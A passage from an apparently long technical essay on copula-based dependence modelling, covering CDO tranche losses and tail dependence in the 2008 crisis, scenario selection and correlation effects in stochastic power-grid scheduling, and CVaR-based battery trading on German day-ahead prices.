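A simpler model shows what correlation does to a large pool. MacKenzie and Spears credit it to Oldrich Vasicek, who developed it between 1987 and 1991. Every borrower has the same probability p of defaulting within a fixed period, and borrower i has the normal score

vᵢ = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ.

The common factor M represents the state of the economy, and εᵢ represents the borrower's own luck. These are independent standard normals, so every pair of borrowers has a latent correlation of ρ. A borrower defaults if vᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(p). Given M, only luck is left, and the probability of default is

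p(M) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ M) / √(1 − ρ) ).

Let p be 5% and ρ be 0.2, and suppose the economy does badly, with M = −2. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645 and √ρ M is −0.894, so the numerator is −0.751. Dividing by √0.8 gives −0.839, and Φ(−0.839) is about 20%. The same formula gives 3.3% for M = 0 and 1.0% for M = 1.

Once M is fixed, the borrowers default independently. In a very large pool their individual outcomes average out, so the share that defaults is almost exactly p(M). With these numbers, more than 20% of the pool defaults whenever M falls below about −2, which has a probability of 2.3%.

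A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) divides the losses on a pool among groups of investors, called tranches. Suppose defaulted loans are worth nothing, junior investors bear losses up to 10% of the pool, mezzanine investors bear the next 10%, and senior investors bear the rest. The table shows each group's expected loss as a share of its own investment, for p = 5%.

| Latent correlation | Junior | Mezzanine | Senior | Chance of any senior loss |
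|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 2.7% | 0.014% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 6.2% | 0.17% | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 9.6% | 0.85% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The pool has an expected loss of 5% in every row. Raising ρ only moves expected loss from junior to senior investors. The senior investors' expected loss rises twelvefold when ρ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and another fivefold from 0.2 to 0.4. Underestimating ρ can therefore make a risky senior investment look almost safe, even though the same error would hardly matter to someone who owned the whole pool.

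### Tail dependence

Senior investors lose money only when many borrowers have very low scores at once, so they need to know whether borrowers stay linked in extreme conditions. The coefficient of lower tail dependence measures this for two quantities with uniform values U₁ and U₂:

λ = lim P(U₁ ≤ q | U₂ ≤ q) as q → 0.

Lower tail dependence is the limiting probability that one quantity is extremely low given that the other is equally low. Upper tail dependence is the same probability for extremely high values.

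For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever ρ is below 1. If one normal score is −z, the other has mean −ρz and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). It therefore falls below −z with probability Φ(−z√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))), which goes to zero as z grows.

Student's t copula keeps the link. To sample from it, a forecaster draws normal scores as before and divides all the scores in a scenario by the same random number, √(W/ν), where W has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When W happens to be small, every score in the scenario becomes larger in size. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the formula

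λ = 2 t_ν₊₁( −√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) ),

where t_ν₊₁ is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the argument is −1.29, the function gives 0.126, and λ is about 0.25. Even with ρ = 0, λ would be 0.08.

λ is a limit, so it doesn't show an investor how much the copulas differ at levels that occur in practice. The next table gives the chance that one quantity is below a given quantile when the other is, for both copulas with ρ = 0.5.

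| Quantile | Gaussian copula | Student's t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 12.9% | 28.8% |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The chance that both quantities are below their 1% quantiles is 0.01% under independence, 0.13% under the Gaussian copula and 0.29% under the Student's t copula. The Gaussian copula has zero tail dependence, but at the 1% level it still makes joint extremes 13 times as likely as they are under independence. That is less than half the chance under the t copula.

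### Why ordinary data reveal little about extremes

Both copulas in the table have a Kendall rank correlation of 1/3, so a correlation estimate can't tell them apart, however precise it is.

The estimate also comes mostly from ordinary conditions. Suppose two quantities have a latent correlation of 0.2 on 95% of days and 0.8 on the other 5%, which are crisis days. The correlation over all days is 0.23. A Gaussian copula with that correlation gives a 0.04% chance that both fall below their 1% quantiles, but during a crisis the chance is 0.38%, even if the marginals don't change.

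Restricting the analysis to extreme observations leaves very little data. In 1,000 independent observations with ρ = 0.5, we would expect both variables to fall below their 1% quantiles together 1.3 times under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 times under the t copula. The probability of seeing exactly two such observations is about 23% under either copula.

Fitting a copula to all the data gives a more stable estimate, but the assumed family determines the estimated tail dependence. Frahm and colleagues tested this on simulated data with no tail dependence (λ = 0). Fitting a t copula gave an average λ of 0.16 with 250 observations and 0.17 with 5,000. The standard deviation of the estimates fell from 0.08 to 0.02, so more data made the wrong answer look more certain. An estimator that assumed no particular family did worse, with averages of 0.36 and 0.24 at the same sample sizes.

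Plots can also suggest tail dependence where there is none. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, one with a correlation of 0.5 and the other with a correlation of 0.9 and higher values. The mixture has no tail dependence, but the points looked much like a sample from a copula with a λ of 0.64. Badly fitted marginals can hide real tail dependence.

The data can still rule out some families, as Patton's tests on American share returns did. But a better overall fit doesn't prove that a copula is right in the far tail, where there may be no observations. The ordinary t copula also treats joint booms and joint busts alike, and uses a single ν for every pair. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) proposes skewed and grouped versions that relax these restrictions but have more parameters to estimate. The choice among such families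 is partly a judgement about what could happen, so a cautious investor would compare losses under several.

### The formula and the 2008 crisis

In February 2009, the journalist Felix Salmon argued in *Wired* that Li's formula had been "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the financial crisis (*Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon, 2009).

The statistical case against the formula is strong. A Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so it may understate the joint extremes that investors in senior tranches are exposed to. The formula also failed to match market prices. If it were right, one value of ρ would reproduce the prices of all the tranches of a CDO. According to MacKenzie and Spears, traders always needed a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the mezzanine ones. On some days in 2005, and more often from 2007, no correlation would reproduce the prices.

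Specialists reply that they had known about these faults for years. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009), in *Credit models and the crisis*, cite a 2006 London conference on what should replace copulas and their own warnings published that year. They had rival models to promote, but interviews from before the crisis support their claim. MacKenzie and Spears spoke to eight quantitative modellers before the summer of 2007, and five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, and the fifth, who came closest to defending it, conceded that it lacked "fat tails".

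This reply shows that the modellers knew the model's faults, but also that knowing a model's faults doesn't stop people from using it. Traders' bonuses depended on their banks counting the expected profit from a long contract immediately, so they needed a valuation that accountants and risk controllers would accept. In practice, that meant a valuation from the model everyone else used.

MacKenzie and Spears found that the derivatives departments that used the most elaborate Gaussian copula models had large but survivable losses. The catastrophic losses came mainly from CDOs built out of mortgage-backed securities, which cost Citigroup $34 billion and the insurer AIG $33 billion. Many investors had relied on the rating agencies to assess these CDOs. The agencies also used Gaussian copula models, but mostly single-period ones that did not need Li's default times.

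In 2001 the agency Standard & Poor's set the correlation between mortgage-backed securities of the same type at 0.3, the same as for companies in one industry. But each of these securities represents a large pool, in which the borrowers' individual luck has mostly averaged out. If two mortgages have a latent correlation of 0.2 within a pool and 0.15 across pools, losses on two large pools have a latent correlation of 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. For a CDO made of many securities, each with a 5% chance of total loss, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the expected loss on the senior tranche from 0.5% to 2.6%.

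The default probabilities were also too low. The agencies estimated them from records that began in the 1990s and covered only one mild recession and almost continuous growth in house prices. In the one-factor formula, if the true default probability is 5% and ρ is 0.2, a run of years with M between 0 and 1 produces default rates of only 1.0% to 3.3%. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical finance, repeats an observation that bankers knew their models were very sensitive to house prices. It also suggests that the bad publicity for Li may be misplaced, since the literature on credit models was much broader than one formula.

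Banks then exploited the ratings. Many investment managers could buy only highly rated securities, so banks could profit from risky assets that the agencies' models rated as safe. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn top ratings for most of the CDO. Such a search favours assets whose risk the model understates, so the model's errors no longer average out across the pool.

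The earlier example, with a 5% default probability and senior investors protected against the first 20% of losses, shows roughly how much the choice of copula mattered compared with its inputs.

| Model | Expected senior loss |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, p = 5%, ρ = 0.2 | 0.17% |
| Same, but ρ = 0.4 | 0.85% |
| Same, but Student's t copula with ν = 4 | 0.9% |
| Same, but p = 10% | 1.2% |

Replacing the Gaussian copula has about the same effect as doubling the correlation, and a smaller effect than doubling the default probability. Tail dependence would have made the senior tranches look riskier, but so would a Gaussian copula with realistic inputs. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that Salmon was wrong to focus on Li, and that the models caused damage only in combination with how the agencies and banks used them. That seems right, although the agencies' models still produced top ratings for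 securities that did not deserve them.

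## Scheduling power plants across connected zones

Some of a grid operator's decisions don't depend on the correlation between wind or solar farms, just as the expected loss on a whole pool of loans doesn't depend on the correlation between defaults. For these decisions, scenarios with the wrong dependence still lead to the right schedule. Other decisions depend on the copula because several farms share one reserve or one power line.

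### Planning against many scenarios

An operator has to start slow power plants and buy reserves hours before knowing how much the wind and sun will deliver. Faster plants can cover a shortfall later, but at a higher price. A two-stage stochastic program finds the schedule with the lowest average cost over a set of scenarios. In the form used by Werner, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, the operator chooses the schedule x that minimises

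f(x) + Σᵢ pᵢ G(x, ξᵢ).

Here f(x) is the cost of the schedule, ξᵢ is scenario i, pᵢ is its probability, and G(x, ξᵢ) is the lowest cost of adjusting the schedule if that scenario occurs. With N sampled scenarios, every pᵢ is 1/N. The schedule is the same in all scenarios, but the adjustments can differ.

For example, suppose demand is 500 megawatts and three equally likely scenarios have 100, 200 and 300 megawatts of wind. Scheduled power costs 50 per megawatt, fast power costs 200, and any surplus is wasted. An operator who plans for the average wind schedules 300 megawatts, falls 100 megawatts short in one of the three scenarios, and pays 21,667 on average. Scheduling 400 megawatts costs 20,000 and leaves no shortfall in any of the three scenarios.

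If all costs and limits are linear, the whole problem is one large linear program with a separate copy of the adjustments for each scenario (Shapiro, 2003, *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*). Planners use a sample of scenarios because there are too many possible outcomes to include them all. For example, 100 independent quantities with three values each have 3¹⁰⁰ combinations. Unit commitment, the yes-or-no choice of which plants to switch on, makes the problem much harder.

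The formula also assumes that the operator sees the whole scenario before making any adjustment. In a 24-hour scenario, the 8 am adjustments can allow for a calm evening that nobody could know about yet, so the plan looks cheaper than it will be.

### When the copula changes the best schedule

Suppose the cost is a sum of terms that each involve only one site, such as a penalty for each farm's forecast error. The expected cost is then the sum of the expected terms, however the sites' outputs depend on each other, so the marginal forecasts alone determine the best schedule.

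A shared reserve breaks this separation. Let two sites have normal forecast errors with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts each and correlation ρ. A reserve that covers the combined shortfall 95% of the time is

1.645 × √(100² + 100² + 2ρ × 100²).

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the combined error | 95% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 MW | 233 MW |
| 0.5 | 173 MW | 285 MW |
| 1 | 200 MW | 329 MW |

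If the correlation is 0.5 and the operator assumes independence, the reserve of 233 megawatts falls short 9% of the time instead of 5%. The effect on cost is smaller, because costs change slowly near the best schedule. If each megawatt of reserve costs 1 and each megawatt of shortage costs 20, the cheapest reserve is the one that is sufficient 95% of the time. Reserve and shortages together then cost 357 on average with the right reserve and 376 with the wrong one, about 5% more. If reserve and shortages make up a twentieth of the operator's total costs, the total rises by only 0.27%.

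The copula also matters when power lines have limited capacity. A positive correlation between two farms' forecast errors makes overloads more likely if the farms feed the same line, but if they are at opposite ends, it reduces the difference between their errors, which affects the flow between them. In a test with three wind farms, *Analytical Solution for Stochastic Unit Commitment Considering Wind Power Uncertainty* (2019) found that total cost rose steadily as the correlation went from −0.4 to 0.4, because the schedule needed more reserve and more spare line capacity. For three equal farms with the same correlation between every pair, the standard deviation of the combined error triples over that range.

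*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) studies how far expected cost can exceed an estimate that assumes independence. For a given decision, the "correlation gap" is the expected cost under the worst joint distribution with the same marginals, divided by the expected cost under independence. If each extra event adds less cost than the one before, the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. For example, suppose a repair crew costs the same for one broken turbine as for several, and each of 100 turbines has a 1% chance of breaking on a given day. The operator needs the crew on 63% of days if failures are independent, and on every day if exactly one turbine breaks each day.

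The gap can be very large if each extra event adds more cost than the last. In one of the paper's examples, customers behind a shared connection each need one unit of capacity with probability one half. With ten customers, nine units cost 9 in advance, ten units cost 12, and a unit bought later costs 1,024. If demands are independent, the probability that all ten customers need power is 1 in 1,024, so buying nine units is best, with an expected cost of 10. If the customers always need power together or not at all, the same choice has an expected cost of 521. Shortages on a grid are more like this example than the repair crew example, because a shortfall at one farm costs more when other farms have already used up the reserve.

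### Removing the dependence between zones

*Economic Dispatch Considering Spatial and Temporal Correlations of Multiple Renewable Power Plants* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported that dispatch based on copula scenarios was more economical than traditional methods. Measuring how much of such a saving comes from correlation requires an experiment that changes only the dependence. Manoharan (2026) did this in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, using public data from two European grids. One grid has nine zones, each a country in or near Central-West Europe, and the other has Germany's four transmission areas.

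The experiment uses a very simple forecast, which is that each zone's renewable output will equal its output an hour earlier.

1. Draw 20 past hours and take the forecast errors of all zones in those hours. Adding them to the current forecast gives 20 scenarios with real dependence.
2. Shuffle each zone's 20 errors separately. This gives 20 scenarios with exactly the same values in each zone but no systematic dependence between zones.
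3. Solve the two-stage program once with each set.
4. Calculate what each schedule would have cost given the actual output.

Manoharan ran ten configurations, each with three random seeds. Seven used current renewable output or up to four times that amount. The other three tripled the output and multiplied the forecast errors by two, four or eight. Before the main runs, Manoharan set 1% of cost as the smallest saving that would matter in practice. An earlier trial with extreme artificial copulas had produced a saving of about 4%.

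The saving from real dependence was below 1% in every configuration. The largest was 0.64%, with errors inflated eightfold, and with errors of realistic size the saving never exceeded 0.5%. In three of the ten configurations, it was indistinguishable from zero. The amount of renewable power wasted hardly changed. The savings also varied between seeds, and in one configuration they were 0.06%, 0.39% and 0.52%.

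Twenty scenarios are too few to represent weak correlations well. Manoharan puts the real correlations between zones at about 0.1 to 0.3, but the standard error of a correlation near zero in a set of 20 is about 0.22, so the shuffled sets often contain chance correlations as large as the real ones. But using more scenarios did not increase the saving. In the configuration with eightfold errors, it fell from 0.64% with 20 scenarios to 0.47% with 50, 0.34% with 100 and 0.21% with 200. At current renewable output, it stayed at or below 0.03%.

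### Why the saving was small

Each zone covers a whole country or a large region, so its forecast errors already include the dependence between the farms inside it. The shuffling removes only the dependence between zones. For nine equal zones with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, this makes the standard deviation of the total 38% too small. That error is substantial, but far smaller than the one from treating hundreds of solar sites as independent.

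Full power lines may also have reduced the effect, because a full line can't bring more power to the importing zone, whose shortages then depend mostly on its own forecast. In the nine-zone grid, lines were at their limits in 67% to 69% of hours, and the lines from Germany to France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland were full nearly all the time. Manoharan chose this grid because its lines often reach their limits, which should let dependence affect the results. When Manoharan varied the line capacity, however, the saving did not grow as the limits tightened.

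Costs that change slowly near the best schedule would shrink the saving further, as in the reserve example.

The main test also covers only one hour at a time and leaves out unit commitment, reserve purchases and limits on how fast plants can change output. Manoharan added a four-hour version in which plants could change output by at most 20% of capacity per hour and had to keep 10% in reserve. The saving was 0.03% at current renewable output and 0.41% with eightfold errors, which shows that ramp limits don't make dependence between zones much more valuable. But this version draws each hour's scenarios independently, so it leaves out the runs of similar errors that determine how much ramping a real schedule needs, and it doesn't test the value of dependence between hours.

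### A Gaussian copula under stress

Manoharan also replaced the real dependence with a Gaussian copula fitted to the rank correlations of the same errors. The table shows the saving compared with assuming independence.

| Renewable output | Size of errors | Real dependence | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Actual | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Doubled | Actual | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Tripled | Actual | 0.16% | 0.16% |
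| Tripled | Eight times actual | 0.65% | −0.90% |

The Gaussian copula did as well as the real dependence when errors were of realistic size, but worse than independence when they were eight times larger. Manoharan suggests that this may be because the Gaussian copula lacks tail dependence. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because independence also lacks tail dependence, and a Gaussian copula with positive correlations makes joint shortfalls more likely than independence does.

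The loss may be partly due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.78% to −0.03% and the other three configurations showed no such loss. If the Gaussian scenarios were fresh draws rather than the same 20 values reordered, they would also have added noise. The comparison with real dependence is more convincing, since the Gaussian copula cost 1.54% more, with an interval from 0.68% to 2.36%.

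### Training forecasts on cost

Manoharan found much larger savings from decision-focused training, which adjusts a forecasting model to reduce the cost of the resulting decisions instead of a forecast score. For each training hour, the program makes a forecast, solves the scheduling problem and calculates the cost given the actual output. The solution also shows how much the cost would change with one more megawatt in each zone. The program uses this to work out which changes to the forecast would have made the schedule cheaper, and adjusts the model accordingly.

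The table compares this method with training the same model on the energy score.

| Grid and conditions | Saving |
|---|---|
| Germany, current renewable output | 2.82% |
| Nine zones, current output | 3.31% |
| Nine zones, output × 1.5 | 4.93% |
| Nine zones, output × 2 | 5.19% |
| Nine zones, current output, shortage price doubled | 2.76% |
| Nine zones, output × 2, shortage price doubled | 4.55% |

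In Germany, the model trained on cost had an 18.5% worse energy score than the model trained on accuracy, but its schedules were cheaper. Training on cost took roughly 5 to 40 times as long as training on accuracy.

These savings came from a different decision problem than the one in the shuffling experiment. Here the operator counts on renewable output equal to the forecast mean minus one standard deviation in each zone, instead of solving a two-stage program. This rule doesn't use correlation. Manoharan first tried to measure the value of dependence with a similar rule, and withdrew the result after finding that correlation could not affect it. So the two sets of savings don't show what either method would achieve in the other's setting.

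The rule also subtracts one standard deviation regardless of prices, so even a perfect forecast may give a poor schedule. Training on cost can compensate by shifting the mean or changing the spread. An operator might get part of the same saving from an ordinary forecast by tuning the number of standard deviations, but Manoharan doesn't report that baseline.

Training on cost can't make up for a forecast format that leaves out dependence. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) gives an example with two events that happen together or not at all. A model that outputs only a separate probability for each event can't represent this, so its decisions can remain suboptimal even after training on cost.

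### Joint forecasts in a system with reserves

*Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) found a larger benefit from joint forecasting. The study used a standard 14-bus network. A bus is a point where plants, loads and lines connect. The demand data came from one city in southern China and were scaled to fit the network's 11 load buses. The operator sets a day-ahead schedule and buys reserves, then adjusts output as demand becomes known, within limits on how fast plants can change output and how much power the lines can carry.

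Their operator also guards against errors in the scenario set by using distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the expected cost under the worst distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues generated the scenarios with three kinds of neural network: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. For each kind, they trained either 11 separate models, one per bus, or one joint model. The table gives average costs in dollars. For the last two columns, they also selected scenarios with a method they had trained on cost.

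| Network | Separate, trained for accuracy | Joint, trained for accuracy | Saving from joint model | Separate, trained on cost | Joint, trained on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 374,706 | 355,685 | 5.1% | 370,978 | 349,300 |
| GAN | 372,536 | 354,610 | 4.8% | 371,052 | 352,048 |
| Diffusion | 367,380 | 360,903 | 1.8% | 366,030 | 354,384 |

Manoharan credits joint forecasting in this study with a gain of 0.34 to 1.66 percentage points. Those figures match only how much more the joint models gained than the separate models from training on cost, as a share of the cost with perfect forecasts. The direct difference between joint and separate models was larger, at 1.8% to 5.1% when both were trained for accuracy.

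Some of this difference may come from better forecasts at each bus rather than from modelling dependence. Zhou and colleagues found that the joint models' errors at individual buses were similar to those of the separate models or slightly smaller, so better marginals probably explain only part of it. But they scored only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, and a reserve depends on outcomes outside that range. Shuffling the joint model's scenarios separately at each bus, as Manoharan did with past errors, would show how much of the difference comes from dependence.

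Dependence should matter more here because the loads come from zones of a single city and are strongly correlated. Forecast errors are also expensive in this system. The schedules in the table cost 12% to 20% more than the $311,305 possible with perfect forecasts. On validation data, the joint models produced cheaper schedules at every radius. The separate models' schedules became much more expensive as the radius shrank, so a large radius made up for some of the dependence that the separate models leave out.

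### How many scenarios a schedule needs

The error of an average over N random scenarios shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many scenarios. Shapiro points out that this rate depends only on how much the cost varies between outcomes, not on how many outcomes are possible.

Estimating tail quantiles takes more scenarios than estimating averages. With N scenarios, the standard error of an estimated quantile at level q is roughly √(q(1 − q)/N) divided by the probability density at that quantile, which is low in the tail. The next table applies this to the two sites with a correlation of 0.5. Its last column shows the average extra cost of using the estimated reserve instead of the best one, at the same prices as before.

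| Scenarios | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the 95% reserve | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 MW | 82 MW | 12% |
| 100 | 17 MW | 37 MW | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 MW | 12 MW | 0.2% |

Assuming independence changed the reserve by 52 megawatts and raised the cost by 5%. With 20 scenarios, sampling noise causes larger errors than this, so the operator would gain more from drawing extra scenarios than from correcting the copula. With 1,000 scenarios, the copula causes more error than sampling noise does.

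A small scenario set also makes the schedule look cheaper than it is, because the optimiser fits the schedule to those particular scenarios. With 20 scenarios, the reserve that looks best can equal the largest sampled shortfall. It appears to cost 323 on average but really costs 399. The operator can get a more accurate figure by calculating the schedule's cost on a large set of new scenarios. To estimate how much more the schedule costs than the best one, Shapiro describes solving the problem again with several independent sets and averaging the optimal costs. This average tends to lie below the true minimum, so the gap between it and the schedule's cost on new scenarios tends to overstate what the operator could still save.

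A single estimate of this kind can be unreliable. For a problem unrelated to power, *Leveraging Decision Diagrams to Solve Two-stage Stochastic Programs with Binary Recourse* (2022) reports a worst-case gap of 10.21% with 10 scenarios, 0.68% with 250, 1.74% with 600 and 0.86% with 850. Because the gap rose again after 250 scenarios, someone who stopped there would have been too confident in the result.

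Risk-averse objectives need even more scenarios. Kang and Liu (2026), in *Dispatch-Embedded Long-Term Tail Risk Assessment and Mitigation via CVaR*, measure risk by the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. With 100 scenarios and a 95% level, that average uses only the worst five.

### Reducing the scenario set

Some planning problems are too slow to solve with a thousand scenarios, although *State-of-the-Art Techniques for Large-Scale Stochastic Unit Commitment* reports that recent methods can handle hundreds on large networks. Scenario reduction replaces a large set with a few representatives. Forward selection, a common method, works like this:

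1. Define a distance between every pair of scenarios.
2. Keep the scenario with the smallest average distance to all the others.
3. Add the scenario that most reduces the average distance from the dropped scenarios to the nearest kept one. Repeat until the set is large enough.
4. Give the probability of each dropped scenario to the nearest kept one.

Reducing the number of scenarios can easily remove the joint extremes that the copula was meant to supply. The crudest method in *Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) keeps a single scenario with every quantity at its expected value, and another keeps only the most probable scenarios. Kang and Liu note that clustering similar scenarios also represents joint extremes poorly.

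Suppose the operator with two sites sorts the combined shortfalls into five equally likely groups and replaces each group with its average. The largest average is 242 megawatts. A reserve of that size covers all five scenarios, but the real chance of a shortage is 8%. The reserve costs only 3% more than the best one, but the cost estimated from the reduced set is a third too low. A reduced set can therefore be good enough for choosing a schedule but useless for measuring that schedule's risk.

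The result depends on the distance. A simple distance compares the megawatts in two scenarios, including differences that have no effect on the schedule. Werner and colleagues instead ask how much extra the operator would pay after planning for scenario j and getting scenario i:

c(i, j) = cost in i of the schedule made for j − cost in i of the schedule made for i.

The new distance was tested on unit commitment with correlated wind scenarios. On a 24-bus system, five scenarios chosen from 200 led to schedules that cost about 2% more than the best schedule for the full set. On a 300-bus system with 1,000 scenarios, the extra cost was 0.4%. Other distances often needed 25 or more scenarios to achieve the same quality. But with 1,000 scenarios, the new distance requires solving 1,000 scheduling problems and almost a million adjustment problems. First narrowing the set to 50 scenarios with a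 distance that is faster to compute cut the time from 45 minutes to about two and a half, with almost no loss of quality.

The distance that takes less computation, from a 2009 paper by Morales and others, compares the costs of two scenarios under a schedule made for average conditions. Bruninx and Delarue objected in 2016 that such a schedule works poorly in extreme scenarios, which makes them look unusually distinct and leads to overcautious plans. They preferred to compare the cost of each scenario under its own best schedule. In the 24-bus test, the 2009 distance gave better results whenever the set had more than one scenario.

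Zhou and colleagues also found that choosing scenarios by statistical similarity can lead to higher costs than choosing them at random. With the joint diffusion model, scenarios chosen by K-medoids, a standard clustering method, led to a cost of $363,307, compared with $357,833 for random ones. Their selector, trained on cost, lowered the cost to $354,384.

Whatever method the operator uses to reduce the scenarios, it should evaluate the schedule on the full original set, as *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026) does, because a cost estimate from the reduced set may leave out the worst outcomes.

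### Testing a schedule with repeated sets

If two scenario sets from the same forecast lead to very different schedules, the result depends on which scenarios happened to be sampled. *Evaluation of scenario-generation methods for stochastic programming* (Kaut and Wallace, 2007) sets out minimum requirements for scenario-generation methods. The lecture notes *Quality measures for scenario trees* (gamma-opt) describe two tests that a planner can run on any such method.

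To test in-sample stability, the planner solves the problem with several independent scenario sets and compares the optimal costs, and perhaps the schedules. To test out-of-sample stability, the planner calculates the cost of each schedule on one large, separate set. If that would take too long, the planner can evaluate each schedule on the sets that produced the others.

The tests can give conflicting results. Two scenario sets may lead to different schedules that cost almost the same in practice, which does little harm. Small sets may also give similar costs that are all too low, because none of the sets contains a rare joint shortfall.

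*Benders Adaptive-Cuts Method for Two-Stage Stochastic Programs* (2022) ran an in-sample test on problems of where to build facilities, with a risk-averse objective. Ten independent sets of 100 scenarios produced as many as four different best solutions to the same problem. With 2,500 scenarios per set, nearly every problem had the same best solution in all ten sets.

Stability tests detect sampling noise but not a wrong copula. If every scenario set comes from the same faulty correlation matrix, the schedules can agree closely and all hold too little reserve. To detect this, the operator has to calculate what the schedules would have cost on past days not used to fit the forecast, using the actual output from those days.

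## Trading a battery on hourly electricity prices

A battery's owner buys electricity in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones, so the profit depends on differences between prices, whereas the size of a reserve depends on a sum of forecast errors. In Germany's day-ahead market, traders submit orders by noon, and an auction then sets a price for every hour of the next day. The owner has to choose the hours before knowing any of the prices and, unlike in a two-stage program, can't adjust the choice later.

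*Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) uses this market to study how the quality of a joint forecast affects trading decisions, and whether trading profits are a good way to compare forecasts. The battery in the study holds 10 megawatt-hours and loses about 5% of the energy when charging and again when discharging.

### Price differences and correlation

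Suppose the owner buys one megawatt-hour in one hour, sells it in a later hour, and loses no energy. The expected profit is the mean price in the later hour minus the mean price in the earlier one, and it doesn't depend on the copula. If both prices have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the profit is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The standard deviation of the sum of the two prices would be σ√(2(1 + ρ)).

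The table assumes normally distributed prices with means of €90 and €100 and a standard deviation of €20 each, as in one of Hirsch and Ziel's simulations. The expected profit is €10 in every row.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard deviation of the sum | Chance that the trade loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €28.3 | €28.3 | 36% |
| 0.4 | €21.9 | €33.5 | 32% |
| 0.8 | €12.6 | €37.9 | 21% |

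If the true correlation is 0.8, independent sampling makes this trade look more than twice as risky as it is. Grothe, Kächele and Krüger (2022) warn in *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* that independent sampling understates the risk in the sum of two hours' prices, which matters to a retailer who has to buy power in both.

Energy losses change the formula slightly. With efficiency η in each direction, the profit is ηPₛ − P_b/η, where P_b is the buying price and Pₛ the selling price, and its variance is

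η²σₛ² + σ_b²/η² − 2ρσ_bσₛ.

Hirsch and Ziel's printed formula has a plus sign before the last term, but their next step uses the correct minus. With η = 0.95, losses raise the standard deviation at a correlation of 0.8 only from €12.6 to €12.8, but they reduce the expected profit from €10 to €0.26.

### Conditional value-at-risk

An owner who only wants to maximize expected profit needs just the mean prices. A more cautious owner also cares about bad days, and can measure them with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) define CVaR at level β as the average loss in the cases where the loss exceeds its β quantile, called the value-at-risk. At the 90% level, CVaR is the average loss on the worst 10% of days.

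Rockafellar and Uryasev show how to calculate CVaR without finding the value-at-risk first. For N equally likely scenarios with losses L₁, …, L_N, it is the minimum over t of

t + (1 / ((1 − β)N)) Σₖ max(Lₖ − t, 0).

For example, suppose a trade loses €12 and €4 in the two worst of ten scenarios, earns €1 in the third worst, and earns at least €5 in the rest. At the 80% level, the formula gives 9 for t = 6, 8 for t = 4 and 9 for t = −3. The minimum over t is 8, which is the average of the two worst losses.

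The same minimisation can choose the trading schedule by varying it together with t. Each max(Lₖ − t, 0) becomes a variable uₖ that must be at least zero and at least Lₖ − t. If the losses are linear in the schedule, this is a linear program. Batteries also need yes-or-no variables, for instance to prevent buying and selling in the same hour.

If the owner can choose only one buying hour and one selling hour, there are 276 possible pairs. A computer can calculate each pair's profit in every scenario, average the worst 10% of that pair's profits, and choose the pair with the highest average, or no trade if every average is negative.

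Correlation now affects the decision. For a normally distributed profit, the average over the worst 10% of days is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. If each price has a standard deviation of €20, the owner trades only when the expected price difference is above €49.6 with independently sampled prices, or above €22.2 with a sampled correlation of 0.8. So if the true correlation is 0.8 and the expected difference is €30, an owner who samples the prices independently leaves the battery idle on a day when it should trade.

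### Changing only the order of the scenarios

Hirsch and Ziel fitted their forecasts to data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on the 1,831 days from 27 December 2018 to the end of 2023. Their main model, DLENAR, gives each hour's price a Student's t distribution that depends on recent prices, fuel costs and the demand left after renewable output. They combined the 24 marginal forecasts in three ways: treating the hours as independent, using one Gaussian copula for all days, and using a separate correlation matrix for each weekday.

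Each version had 2,500 scenarios a day, or about 110 million hourly prices over the whole test. All three versions contained the same prices for each hour. Hirsch and Ziel changed only how the prices were combined into scenarios, by reordering them according to ranks drawn from the copula. Keeping the prices the same matters because CVaR at the 90% level uses only the worst 250 scenarios, so a few extreme prices in only one version could change the chosen trade.

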